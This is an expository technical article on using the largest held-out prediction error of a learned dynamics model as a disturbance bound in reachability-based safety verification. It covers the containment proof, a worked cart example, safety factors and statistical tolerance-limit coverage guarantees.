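# The largest held-out prediction error of a learned dynamics model as a disturbance bound in reachability analysis

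## Learned dynamics models, prediction errors and reachable sets

A dynamics model is a function that predicts a system's next state from its current state and input. For a quadrotor, the state might be its position, tilt and velocities, and the input might be the thrust of each rotor. Engineers can often derive this function from physics. When that is too hard, as with a robot pushing an awkward object across a table, they record how the system behaves and fit a function, often a neural network, to the recordings. The fitted function is called a learned dynamics model, and it always has some error.

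Reachability analysis is a family of methods for proving that a controller keeps a system out of danger. These methods compute all the states the system could reach and check that none of them is unsafe. If the computation uses a learned model, the proof applies to the model, and the real system will behave a little differently. A common way to account for this difference is to test the model on held-out data, find its largest one-step prediction error, and allow for an error of up to that size at every step of the computation. People disagree about how strong a safety guarantee this error bound can support.

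### Residuals and held-out data

The data are a collection of transitions, each recording a state, the input at that moment and the state that followed. Gupta and Hwang (2020) give an early and fairly complete version of the procedure in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*. They split the transitions into training and validation sets, train a neural network on the training set by minimising its mean squared prediction error, and estimate the size of the model's errors on the validation set.

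The data are split because a flexible network can fit its training transitions almost exactly, including their noise, so its errors on them are too small. A milder form of the same problem appears when an engineer trains twenty networks and keeps the one that does best on the validation data. That network's validation errors are also too small, because they were used to select it. Strictly, held-out data are transitions used neither to fit the model nor to choose between models.

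Write f(x, u) for the model's prediction from state x and input u. The residual at time t is the observed next state minus the one-step prediction:

r(t) = x(t+1) − f(x(t), u(t)).

If the model predicts that a cart will be at 2.13 m and the cart is at 2.10 m, the residual is −0.03 m. Each prediction starts from the state that the sensors recorded, so errors do not accumulate from one residual to the next. The reachability computation accounts for that accumulation.

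When the state has several components, the engineer has to choose a norm to measure the size of the residual. Using the largest component in absolute value gives a box of possible errors, and using Euclidean length gives a ball. A single bound is poorly suited to both position in metres and angular rate in radians per second, which is why Gupta and Hwang keep a separate bound for each dimension. Below, |r| is the size of a residual in the chosen norm, and w is the held-out maximum, the largest |r| in the held-out data.

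A residual also mixes different kinds of error. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, write each observed residual as the model's error at that state and input plus an observation error. The data contain only the sum, so an engineer cannot tell from the residuals alone whether a large w comes from a bad model or a bad sensor reading.

### What a reachable set proves

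The reachable set at time t is the set of all states the system can be in at t, starting from anywhere in a given initial set. The sequence of these sets over a run is a reachable tube. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes forward analysis, which covers every way the system may evolve from the initial states, and backward analysis, which covers every way it might evolve towards the unsafe ones. Gupta and Hwang use both. They compute the forward tube and declare the controller safe if the tube does not intersect the unsafe set. If it does, they compute the backward tube from the unsafe set to find which starting states, if any, are still acceptable.

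A reachable set accounts for every starting state in a continuous range, whereas even ten thousand simulated runs check only the starting states that were simulated. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so tools compute a larger set that contains it. This overestimate cannot make a safety proof wrong, because if the larger set misses an obstacle, so does the exact set. If the larger set touches the obstacle, the result is inconclusive, since the overlap may consist entirely of states the system can never reach.

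A bound or a set is sound if it is guaranteed to contain every possible behaviour, with no allowed probability of failure. The set of all states is always sound but useless, so the practical aim is a sound set that is also small. Soundness is always relative to some description of the system. Huang and colleagues call a tube uniformly sound over a class of model errors if it contains the trajectory for every error function in the class, from every initial state, at every time step. Computing such a tube does not establish whether the real system's model error belongs to the class.

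### The recipe

With these pieces in place, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Split the recorded transitions and fit the model f to the training part.
2. Compute the residual on each of the N held-out transitions.
3. Take the largest residual size, w. This is the disturbance bound.
4. Replace the prediction f(x, u) by the set of all f(x, u) + d with |d| ≤ w.
5. Begin with the initial set X(0). At each step, pass the current set through the controller and the model, then add the disturbance set D = {d : |d| ≤ w}.
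6. Compare each set with the unsafe set, up to the last step of interest. If they never overlap, declare the controller safe for that horizon.

The addition in step 5 is a Minkowski sum. For two sets A and B, this sum is written A ⊕ B and consists of every a + b with a in A and b in B. For example, [−1, 1] ⊕ [−0.05, 0.05] = [−1.05, 1.05], which moves each end of the first interval outwards by 0.05.

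The analysis uses no probabilities after step 3. The disturbance d may take any allowed value at each step, regardless of its earlier values, so Gupta and Hwang treat it as an adversary that pushes the system in the worst direction available. Their step 3 differs slightly from the one above because they derive a high-confidence interval for each dimension from the validation errors instead of taking the maximum. One of the methods Huang and colleagues compare against is very similar to this recipe. They call it global calibration, and it computes one residual bound from all the observations and applies it everywhere.

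### The containment proof, and its condition

Let π be the controller, so that u(t) = π(x(t)). The tool computes sets that satisfy

X(t+1) ⊇ {f(x, π(x)) : x in X(t)} ⊕ D.

*Claim.* If the true initial state lies in X(0) and every residual along the system's trajectory during the first k steps has size at most w, then the true state x(t) lies in X(t) for every t from 0 to k.

*Proof.* The claim holds at t = 0 by assumption. Suppose it holds at some t < k. By the definition of the residual, the true next state is

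x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) + r(t).

Since x(t) is in X(t), the first term belongs to the set of predictions from X(t). Since |r(t)| ≤ w, the second term belongs to D. Their sum therefore belongs to the Minkowski sum, which X(t+1) contains. By induction the claim holds up to k. ∎

The argument makes few assumptions. The network can have any architecture, and the residuals can be random, systematic or adversarial. They need to be small only along the path that the system takes. Huang and colleagues prove containment for their own method by the same induction, but with a different disturbance set. At each step, they recompute a box of possible errors from all the observed residuals and a limit on how fast the model's error can change, which the user must supply.

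The dispute is about whether w is at least as large as every residual on the run that the engineer wants to certify, as the proof requires. By construction, w bounds every residual in the held-out data, but the run consists of different transitions, which nobody has observed yet. Extending the bound to them requires a further assumption or argument.

Authors often assume that the errors measured on data bound the true disturbance. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025), a paper on model predictive control (control by repeated replanning), draws a box around the disturbances it estimates from data and assumes that the box contains the true disturbance set. Gupta and Hwang assume that, at each state, some d in their error set brings the learned model closer to the true dynamics. This is too weak for their safety verdict, because the induction needs a d that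 makes the model match the true dynamics exactly.

A new residual larger than the bound is called an exceedance. After an exceedance, the proof no longer guarantees that the computed set contains the true state. The state may still be inside the set if the other errors on the run were small enough to leave some slack.

### A running example

A cart moves along a straight track, and x is its distance in metres from the middle. The learned model is f(x, u) = 1.2x + u. Without control, the cart drifts outwards. A controller that applies u = −0.3x changes the prediction to 0.9x, and a weaker controller that applies u = −0.1x changes it to 1.1x. In general, the model and controller together form a closed loop that predicts ax, where a is the gain. The largest residual among N = 1,000 held-out transitions is w = 0.05.

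Let z(t) be the predicted path, so z(t+1) = az(t), and let e(t) = x(t) − z(t) be the gap between the cart and the prediction. The true cart obeys x(t+1) = ax(t) + r(t). Subtracting gives e(t+1) = ae(t) + r(t), and if the starting position is known exactly, e(0) = 0. Unrolling this k times gives

e(k) = r(k−1) + a·r(k−2) + a²·r(k−3) + … + a^(k−1)·r(0).

Each old error arrives multiplied by a power of the gain. If every residual is at most w in size and a is positive, then e(k) can be no larger than w(1 + a + a² + … + a^(k−1)), and summing the geometric series gives the half-width of the error interval:

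**w(1 − a^k)/(1 − a)**, or kw when a = 1.

| Steps k | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

With a = 0.9, the half-width rises towards w/(1 − a) = 0.5 and never passes it. With a = 1.1, it reaches about 2.9 after 20 steps and keeps growing. If the cart starts in the middle of a track that ends 1 m away on either side, the recipe certifies the stronger controller (a = 0.9) for a run of any length. It stops certifying the weaker one (a = 1.1) at step 12, when the half-width reaches 1.07. If the starting position is uncertain by ρ either way, the set at step k is wider by a^k·ρ on each side.

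The intervals are as small as they can be for this w, because a cart whose residual is +0.05 at every step lands exactly on the edge. A residual modestly above w can therefore take the cart outside the intervals. With a = 0.9 and a steady residual of 0.06, the cart is 0.53 m from the prediction after 20 steps, while the certified half-width is 0.44 m.

For a linear system with many state variables, the gain becomes a matrix A and the formula has the same form. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, write the noise's contribution to the k-step error as a sum of past noise vectors, each multiplied by a power of A. They also point out that, with one-step residuals, the reachable set at step k therefore contains k separate error sets, one for each step so far.

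### Where the disturbance set enters a real computation

A neural network has no single gain, so a tool has to bound its output over a whole set of inputs. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool built to run on graphics processors that does this one step at a time. DiffReach stores the current set as a centre, a linear part that tracks how the coordinates vary together, and an interval that bounds whatever the linear part leaves out. It passes the set through the network using CROWN, a verification method that finds two linear functions, one below the network's output and one above it for every input in the set. DiffReach includes the gap between these functions in the interval, so the new set contains everything the network could output for those inputs.

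The update in the published algorithm is X(k+1) = f(X(k), u(k)), with no D. Uncertainty enters only once, as a box of radius ε around the initial state that represents sensing errors, modelling errors and outside disturbances. Shen and Chou acknowledge that their guarantees concern the learned dynamics, and they suggest incorporating calibrated model-error bounds into the reachable sets. For the recipe above with a box-shaped D, this would be a one-line change that widens the stored interval by w in each direction at every step.

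Adding an error box at every step makes the reachable set much larger than adding it only at the start. In the running example, a box of radius 0.05 at the start contributes 0.05·a^20 to the set's radius after 20 steps, which is 0.006 for a = 0.9 and 0.34 for a = 1.1. Adding the same box at every step contributes 0.44 and 2.9, respectively.

A second 2026 tool, from *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues), already includes the per-step term. It plans a path and a feedback controller together for a system whose next state is f(x, u) plus a disturbance. Each component of the raw disturbance lies between −1 and 1, and a matrix E scales it to physical size. Setting E to w times the identity matrix gives the box in the recipe.

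Their tool then linearises f around the planned path. For each step j before k, it computes a matrix Φ(k, j) that carries a disturbance at step j forward to the state at step k. The half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of Φ(k, j)E, added up over all j before k. For the cart, Φ(k, j) is a^(k−1−j), and the sum is the formula above.

Linearising introduces another error, which Fang and colleagues bound and add to the disturbance set. They tested the effect of omitting this term on a neural model of a robot pushing a T-shaped object, and simulated runs left the tube. Including the term made the tubes 99% larger on average and kept every run inside. A tube that omits one source of error can therefore fail in practice, even without a contrived worst case.

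The learned model's own error is a further source, but they do not formally consider it. In their planar quadrotor test, the disturbance size (0.05 on each of the two velocities, zero elsewhere) is likewise part of the problem definition and does not come from residuals. For ways to add learning error, they refer to other work, including *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which tightens the safety constraints to account for a calibrated model error and proves containment with a stated probability. Their theorems hold for whatever w an engineer supplies.

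### Four views of the number

What the held-out maximum is worth as a value for w depends on whom one asks.

- **A working bound.** On the engineering view, w is a reasonable measured allowance for model error, to be used with judgement and checked in testing, much like other tolerances in a design.
- **A probabilistic bound.** On the statistical view, w limits all but a small fraction of future residuals, with a confidence that depends on N, provided that the new transitions come from the same source as the held-out ones.
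- **An unsound substitute.** On the formal-verification view, a proof needs the worst-case residual, the supremum over every state, input and noise value that the safety claim covers, and no finite sample can show that w is that large.
- **A starting point for extrapolation.** On the extreme-value view, w and the other large residuals are evidence about the tail of the error distribution, from which one can estimate how much larger the errors could get.

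## The held-out maximum used as a working error bound

The engineer's first reason for using w is that robust control methods need a numerical bound on the disturbance. A reachability tool, for example, takes a disturbance set as input. The engineer learned a model because the true equations of motion were unavailable, so the set cannot be derived from them. The usual alternative to measuring is to guess high. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) explains that a set large enough to contain every conceivable disturbance may leave the controller with few or no states from which it can safely start.

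Measuring w, by contrast, takes one pass of the model over data the engineer already has. An engineer who suspects that w is too small can also calculate how much larger it would have to be to change the result. In the running example, the stronger controller's error interval levels off at 10w on either side, so on the 1 m track this controller passes for any w below 0.1, which is twice the measured 0.05. The weaker controller (a = 1.1) is much more sensitive to w. Raising w from 0.05 to 0.075 cuts the longest run that the recipe certifies from 11 steps to 8.

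The reachability computation is also conservative, because it allows for the worst error at every step, always in the same direction. Real errors seldom follow that pattern, so a run can often stay within the computed reachable set even if a few errors exceed the bound.

This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it is misleading to report "safe" without describing the judgement that went into choosing w.

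### Three standard deviations from validation errors

Gupta and Hwang treat estimating the error bound as a separate problem and use an existing technique for it. In their ground-robot experiments, they set the bound for each coordinate at plus or minus three standard deviations of the validation errors. For networks trained on 300, 600 and 1,000 transitions, the standard deviations of the error in x were 0.00114, 0.00045 and 0.00031, which give bounds of about 0.0034, 0.0014 and 0.0009.

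Three standard deviations can be more or less than the held-out maximum. If the errors are Gaussian with mean zero, 0.27% of them lie beyond three standard deviations, so the largest of N errors is more likely than not to exceed that level once N passes about 260. With N = 1,000, the largest is typically about 3.4 standard deviations. On a large validation set, Gupta and Hwang's box is therefore a little smaller than the recipe's. If the errors are not Gaussian, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most one error in nine lies more than three standard deviations from the mean.

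Besides the assumption about the error set, Gupta and Hwang assume that the network has a finite Lipschitz constant and that its outputs stay within a fixed range. Networks with common activation functions such as tanh satisfy both. Gupta and Hwang also assume that there is a well-behaved function l(s) that is zero or negative on the region of interest, here an obstacle, and positive everywhere else.

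That function is the starting point for their Hamilton–Jacobi computation. A Hamilton–Jacobi equation is a partial differential equation for a value function V(s, t), defined for every state s and time t. At the final time V equals l, so the states with V ≤ 0 are the obstacle itself. Solving the equation backwards in time enlarges this region into the backward tube. Write p₁, …, pₙ for the components of the gradient of V, and d₁, …, dₙ for the error bounds. Along the model's motion, with the error acting as an adversary that pushes towards the obstacle, V changes at the rate

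∇V · f(s, π(s)) − (|p₁|d₁ + … + |pₙ|dₙ).

The worst error is always at a corner of the box, where each component has its maximum size and the opposite sign to pᵢ, so the solver can compute it directly without a search. The grid of states takes up most of the computing time, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The ground robot was simulated, its state was its two-dimensional position, and it had to avoid two rectangular obstacles. For each network, Gupta and Hwang trained three controllers, for 100, 300 and 600 episodes. Since they had the simulator's equations, they could also compute the forward tube under the true dynamics. In all nine cases, this tube looked like the one computed with the network, and both hit the second obstacle, so the controller was unsafe. They then compared the safe starting positions found by the backward tube with those found by sampling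 trajectories. The match was best for the first network, which had the largest error bound, and slightly worse for the other two. They also tested one controller for a simulated UAV with a three-dimensional state. It was unsafe too, and the backward tube gave a smaller set of safe starting positions than sampling did, so the difference was conservative.

These results are good evidence that the solver works, but weak evidence about the error bound. All ten controllers were unsafe, so the experiments could not test whether an overly large bound would make the method reject a safe one. They also provide little information about the danger of a bound that is too small. The ground robot's bounds were at most a few thousandths of a unit, while its start and goal were 7.5 units apart, so a bound of zero would probably have led to the same verdicts.

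Gupta's master's thesis on the same method, *Safety Verification of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, describes the method's output as a yes-or-no answer in the presence of bounded noise. This description treats the confidence interval simply as a bound.

### A robot arm designed with a margin

In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020) set their error bound by adding a margin to a measured maximum. They built a predictive controller that moves the hand of a KUKA robot arm to a target while avoiding obstacles. Their nominal model is kinematic rather than learned. It assumes that the joints accelerate exactly as commanded, which the arm's low-level controllers make roughly true. Their neural network imitates the predictive controller in order to run faster.

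To set the bound, they ran the arm and compared each 400-millisecond step with the model's prediction. The largest mismatch in any component was 0.06, but they designed for 0.1 "as a precaution". After a change of norm, this bound enters the same geometric series as in the running example, with the gain replaced by the rate at which the feedback shrinks old errors.

In thousands of runs, each with its own start and target, the arm never came close to an obstacle. Nubert and colleagues attribute this to the bound and describe the arm's operation as safe but conservative. However, the runs tested the bound together with worst-case propagation, obstacle shapes larger than the real obstacles, and a new plan every 400 milliseconds. The arm could have stayed clear of the obstacles even if the mismatch had occasionally exceeded 0.1, and they don't report how often it did.

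Their faster controller uses a network that imitates the original controller but does not reproduce it exactly, so they divided the total disturbance allowance between the network's deviation and the model's mismatch. In simulation, the network stayed within its share at only about 90% of the sampled points, yet the real arm had no failures in the reported experiments. This suggests that the method can tolerate errors in its inputs. It also means that the absence of collisions is weak evidence that the bound held.

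### How recent work sets the number

*Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (Shi and Jones, 2025) has the closest recent match to the recipe, a box that extends in each dimension to 1.5 times the largest residual in the calibration data. Shi and Jones use a linear model with two state variables, which they deliberately made wrong by shifting every matrix entry by a random amount of up to 0.1. The residuals therefore contain both model error and noise.

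Shi and Jones's controller may occasionally violate its state constraints, but the average rate of violations must stay below a target. The proof of that property needs a box that contains every disturbance. They know such a box when the model is exact, but they cannot derive one when the model is wrong, because the model error depends on the state and the state may leave its limits. They instead use a box of 1.5 times the largest held-out error. After running 30 simulated trials, they checked that the box had contained every disturbance, and it had in all 30.

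More papers should include that check, but this test was easy to pass. The noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, cut off at 3, and the largest of 1,000 such values in one dimension is typically about 2.9. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 4.4, well above the cutoff, which leaves room for the model error.

In *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019) propose the plain maximum as the error bound for an LSTM, a neural network with an internal memory. They feed the same inputs to the network and the plant for a whole run, record the differences in output, and look for the smallest ball that contains the differences from K sampled runs. Its radius is the largest difference recorded. Because these errors are measured over a whole run, they can include accumulated error that one-step residuals leave out.

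Terzi and colleagues take the number of runs from a theorem in scenario optimisation, a branch of mathematics concerned with optimising against sampled constraints. If a new run may exceed the radius with probability at most ε, and the engineer wants confidence 1 − β in that statement, it is enough to have

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

For ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, K is 1,582. Their data come from 20 experiments on a simulated chemical reactor, each with 2,000 samples taken ten seconds apart. On a real reactor, 1,582 runs of that length would take a year. They present the procedure as a sketch and do not apply it in their control experiment.

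Other papers vary the recipe further:

- *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) applies the rule of three standard deviations to a drone. The disturbance is whatever remains after subtracting a simple physical model's prediction from the next state, and the rule relies on a Gaussian describing it well enough.
- *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes*, which assumes that its measured box contains the true one, collects its disturbances by letting the system move without input from states close to the origin. The sample says nothing direct about errors further away.
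- *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026) does not measure a maximum. It assumes a high-probability bound on the model error over a region that contains the relevant flight paths.
- *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) tests robot controllers with randomly perturbed link masses and inertias, and with margins that the user chooses for the state limits and obstacles. Its authors state that these margins are not an exhaustive description of the model's uncertainty.

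*Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* instead starts from a disturbance set that the engineer already trusts to be large enough, and shrinks it to the smallest scaled copy that contains every disturbance seen so far. If a new disturbance falls outside the copy, the copy grows, but never beyond the original set. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) also updates its learned sets while the controller runs. An engineer with a trustworthy outer bound can fall back on it if the data are unrepresentative, but the recipe has no bound other than w.

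### Sizing the set so that it contains the data

Reachset-conformant identification selects the disturbance set based on the reachable sets it produces. According to *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025), Althoff and Dolan introduced the idea in 2012, and Roehm and colleagues defined it formally in 2016. A model is reachset-conformant to a system if its reachable set contains every output the system can produce, at every time step and for every permitted starting state and input sequence. If a conformant model's reachable sets avoid an unsafe region, the real system avoids it too.

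Nobody can test every starting state and input, so in practice engineers require containment only for recorded runs. In the procedure that *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) describes, the engineer first fixes a nominal model, either from physics or by fitting it to a separate data set. The engineer then adds uncertain quantities, such as disturbances and measurement noise, each confined to a set of adjustable size. An optimiser picks the sizes that make the reachable sets as small as possible while keeping every recorded output inside. A simpler method, which *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) lists among earlier work, gradually enlarges the added sets until the reachable sets contain all the measurements. For linear models, *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems*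 (2021) shows that the objective and constraints are linear in the sizes, so a linear program can find the best ones.

The resulting bound can be smaller than the largest residual. Suppose that one recorded run of the cart with the stronger controller has residuals of 0.01, 0.05 and −0.05 m. The maximum is 0.05. The cart's distance from its predicted path is

- 0.01 after one step,
- 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.059 after two,
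- 0.9 × 0.059 − 0.05 = 0.003 after three.

With a per-step bound of α, the error intervals have half-widths of α, 1.9α and 2.71α. All three positions lie within these intervals once 1.9α reaches 0.059, so an α of about 0.031 is enough. The reachable sets contain the whole run even though two of its three residuals are larger than α, because two errors of 0.031 produce about the same total error as an error of 0.01 followed by one of 0.05. The required α depends on where the recording starts. If it had started one step later, the first error would have been 0.05, and α would have had to be 0.05.

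*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) also offers two stricter conditions. Trace conformance requires a single sequence of disturbances that reproduces the whole recorded output. Simulation conformance requires that the model can reach each measured state in one step from the previous measured state. For the cart, whose position is its entire state, either condition returns α to 0.05. More generally, if the only uncertainty is one additive error per state variable, simulation conformance gives the largest residual in each variable, which is the recipe's number computed on the data used for sizing.

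The methods differ in how much they fit to those data. The held-out maximum is one number, computed from transitions that had no influence on the model. Conformant identification may adjust many sizes at once to enclose the recorded runs as tightly as possible, so the same runs cannot also serve as an independent test. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff account for this with a bound that depends on the number of sizes. With m adjustable sizes and n independent recorded runs, the average probability that the model conforms to a new run from the same source is at least 1 − m/(n + 1). For a pendulum with five sizes and 500 runs, this is 99.0%. The bound applies to a whole run of the recorded length, which makes it more relevant to safety than a bound for one transition.

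They also derived a version that holds with a chosen confidence, and tested it by repeating the pendulum identification 2,400 times. At 99% confidence, up to 24 repetitions could fall below the guaranteed coverage, and 5 did. Across their experiments, which include recordings from an industrial robot, their models covered unseen behaviour more reliably than the baselines, one of which was a box built from residuals. Their sets were also similar in size or smaller. They acknowledge that finite data cannot certify conformance for every possible run.

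### What a safety factor adds

Nubert and colleagues designed for errors up to 1.67 times the maximum they measured, and Shi and Jones for errors up to 1.5 times theirs. Neither paper gives a probability that errors will stay within the enlarged bound. To calculate one, an engineer has to assume something about how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose w, the largest residual on 1,000 held-out transitions, is exactly the level that one new residual in 1,000 exceeds. For four error distributions, the table gives the chance that a new residual exceeds 1.5w, and the multiple of w that a new residual would exceed with a chance of one in a million.

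| Distribution of residual sizes | Chance of exceeding 1.5w | Factor needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform up to a hard limit | 0 | 1.001 |
| Gaussian | 1 in 1.25 million | 1.49 |
| Exponential | 1 in 32,000 | 2.0 |
| Power law, chance falling as 1/size² | 1 in 2,250 | 32 |

For Gaussian errors, a factor of 1.5 is excellent. For the power law, it makes exceedances only 2.25 times rarer, since 1.5² = 2.25.

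Rare faults are even harder to cover with a safety factor. Suppose a wheel slips in one transition out of 5,000 and causes an error of ten times w. A held-out set of 1,000 transitions has an 82% chance of containing no slip, in which case multiplying its maximum error by 1.5 still gives a bound too small to cover one.

A margin is easier to defend when physics indicates how the errors grow. On the robot arm, Nubert and colleagues found that the mismatch was roughly proportional to the commanded acceleration. If that holds beyond the sampled range, designing for 0.1 instead of 0.06 covers accelerations up to about 1.67 times the largest in the sample. They suggest replacing the constant with a bound of the form c₀ + c₁|u| + c₂|v|, where u is the commanded acceleration and v is the joint velocity. An engineer can test this bound by running the arm at higher accelerations and velocities.

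A rough margin can also be a stopgap. When a design changes, for example because a supplier replaces a brake component, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues first inflate the uncertainty sets so work can continue, then recalibrate them on measurements from the new hardware. They claim a statistical guarantee only for the recalibrated sets.

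## The held-out maximum as a bound on a fraction of future errors

The largest held-out residual, w, gives a probabilistic bound on the fraction of future residuals that exceed it, provided the held-out and future residuals are all independent draws from a single distribution. The bound holds whatever the shape of that distribution, whereas attaching a probability to a safety factor requires the engineer to assume a shape. Consecutive transitions from one run seldom satisfy the sampling condition, but the independent case is the natural place to start because the mathematics is short and exact.

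### The coverage of the largest residual

Let F(s) be the probability that a new residual has size at most s. The coverage of w is then C = F(w). F is fixed but unknown. Since w depends on which transitions the engineer recorded, collecting the data again would change both w and C.

Suppose for now that residual sizes have a continuous distribution, so that no two are ever exactly equal. Pick a tolerable exceedance rate ε, such as 1%, and let s* be the smallest level that only a fraction ε of residuals exceed. The coverage of w falls short of 1 − ε only if w is below s*, and w is below s* only if all N held-out residuals are. Each of them is below s* with probability 1 − ε. Since they are independent, the probabilities multiply:

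**P(C < 1 − ε) = (1 − ε)^N.**

Writing c for 1 − ε gives P(C < c) = c^N for every c between 0 and 1. This is the Beta(N, 1) distribution. Its density is N·c^(N−1), which for large N is concentrated just below 1, and its mean is

∫ c · N·c^(N−1) dc = N/(N + 1),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. On average, then, a new residual exceeds w with probability 1/(N + 1).

The distribution of coverage does not depend on F, so it is the same for errors with a hard limit and errors with a very heavy tail. The two cases differ in how large w is and in how far later errors exceed it, but the formula contains no information about either.

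Real residuals have ties because sensors round their readings. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, proved that ties cannot make the guarantee worse. To allow for ties in the argument above, let s* be the smallest level with F(s*) ≥ 1 − ε. The coverage still falls short only if all N residuals are strictly below s*, and each is below it with probability at most 1 − ε. So (1 − ε)^N becomes an upper limit on the chance of falling short instead of its exact value.

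When residuals can tie, the true chance that coverage falls below 99% can be far smaller than the formula's bound. If 5% of residuals share the largest possible size, coverage is below 99% only when the sample contains no residual of that size. For N = 299, the chance of this is about one in 4.6 million, while the formula's bound is 5%.

### How many transitions to hold out

Let δ be the chance of falling short that the engineer will accept, so that 1 − δ is the confidence. Requiring (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

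**N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).**

| Largest acceptable exceedance rate ε | Chance δ of falling short | Held-out transitions N |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 1% | 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | one in a million | 13,809 |

For small ε, N is close to ln(1/δ)/ε, so it grows only logarithmically in 1/δ but in proportion to 1/ε. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies N by less than five. Reducing the exceedance rate ε tenfold multiplies N by ten, and a rate of one in a million needs about three million transitions at 95% confidence.

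An engineer who already has the data can solve for ε instead, which gives ε = 1 − δ^(1/N). In the running example, N = 1,000 and w = 0.05 m. With 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of new residuals exceed 0.05 m. The figure is 0.46% with 99% confidence and 1.4% with 99.9999% confidence. These percentages apply to one transition, and a long run has many transitions in which the residual could exceed 0.05 m.

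For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, the formula also lowers the number of runs needed from Terzi and colleagues' 1,582 to 688, because their radius is a single maximum.

Holding out more transitions leaves fewer for training, and a model trained on less data usually has larger residuals. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, measured a similar trade-off for sets fitted directly to the end states of simulated quadrotor trajectories. They had 3,000 trajectories and accepted a one-in-a-billion chance that their upper bound on the share of trajectories ending outside the set would be wrong. When they fitted the set to 2,990 trajectories and tested it on 10, none of the 10 ended outside, but the bound was still 87.4%, which is useless. Testing on 100 gave a bound of 18.7%, and testing on 2,000 gave 1.9%. The set fitted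 to the remaining 1,000 was about as large as those fitted to more.

They compared this with a method that uses all 3,000 trajectories for fitting and derives its guarantee from how many of them affect the solution. That method gave a limit of 5.1% and took five and a half hours, while fitting and testing separately took less than a minute.

### From factory parts to robust control

The formula is much older than learned dynamics models. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wilks, S. S*, the statistician Samuel Wilks invented statistical tolerance limits after Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of quality control, asked how to make guarantees about mass-produced parts. Wilks published the sample sizes in 1941, and the bibliography of his survey *Order statistics* (1948) lists extensions by Wald and by Scheffé and Tukey.

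*Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* summarises Wilks's equation, which gives the sample size at which the smallest and largest sample values enclose a desired proportion of any continuous population with a specified probability. A bound based on the held-out maximum uses only the upper limit, and *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits*, a set of printed tables, gives sample sizes for this one-sided case. The problem is the same whether the measured quantity is the diameter of a bolt or the size of a residual.

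Control theorists derived the formula while working on a different problem, finding the worst behaviour of a control system over all values of its uncertain parameters. This is often computationally intractable. In *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997) treated the parameters as random and derived explicit bounds, much smaller than the classical ones, on the number of samples required for a chosen accuracy and confidence. Chen and Zhou credit the result for the largest sampled value to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene and, independently, to Khargonekar and Tikku, and show that no smaller N suffices when the distribution is continuous.

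In that setting, an engineer might draw 299 sets of parameters, compute how close the closed loop comes to instability for each, and keep the worst value. A random number generator produces the samples, so they are independent and follow the distribution the engineer chose. The formula is the same for residuals, but residuals come from a physical machine, so whether the assumptions hold depends on how the data were collected.

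### Average coverage and the data set in hand

The results so far give two different guarantees, and papers sometimes quote one where a reader might expect the other. The mean N/(N + 1) is an average over data sets. It follows because, if all orderings of the N held-out residuals and one new residual are equally likely, the new one is the largest with probability 1/(N + 1). This requires only that the residuals are exchangeable, which is weaker than independence.

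The formula with ε and δ is a PAC guarantee. It concerns the coverage of the specific w the engineer will use, and it holds only with a stated confidence because the held-out data that produced w may be unrepresentative.

If a hundred teams each record 1,000 independent transitions from the same robot and take their largest residual as w, the fraction of future residuals that exceed w averages about 0.1% across the teams. That fraction is above 0.1% for about 37 teams, including about five for which it is above 0.3%, and it is below 0.005% for about five others. A team cannot tell from its own 1,000 residuals which group it is in.

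Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023), in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, draw the same distinction. They point out that the average guarantee assumes a fresh data set for every new prediction, whereas an engineer doing reachability analysis may have only one. Their method approximates a reachable set from sampled end states. It fits a polynomial to the training data, and the polynomial is large where the data are sparse. It then takes the polynomial's largest value over the N calibration states as a threshold. The approximate reachable set consists of all states where the polynomial is at or below this threshold.

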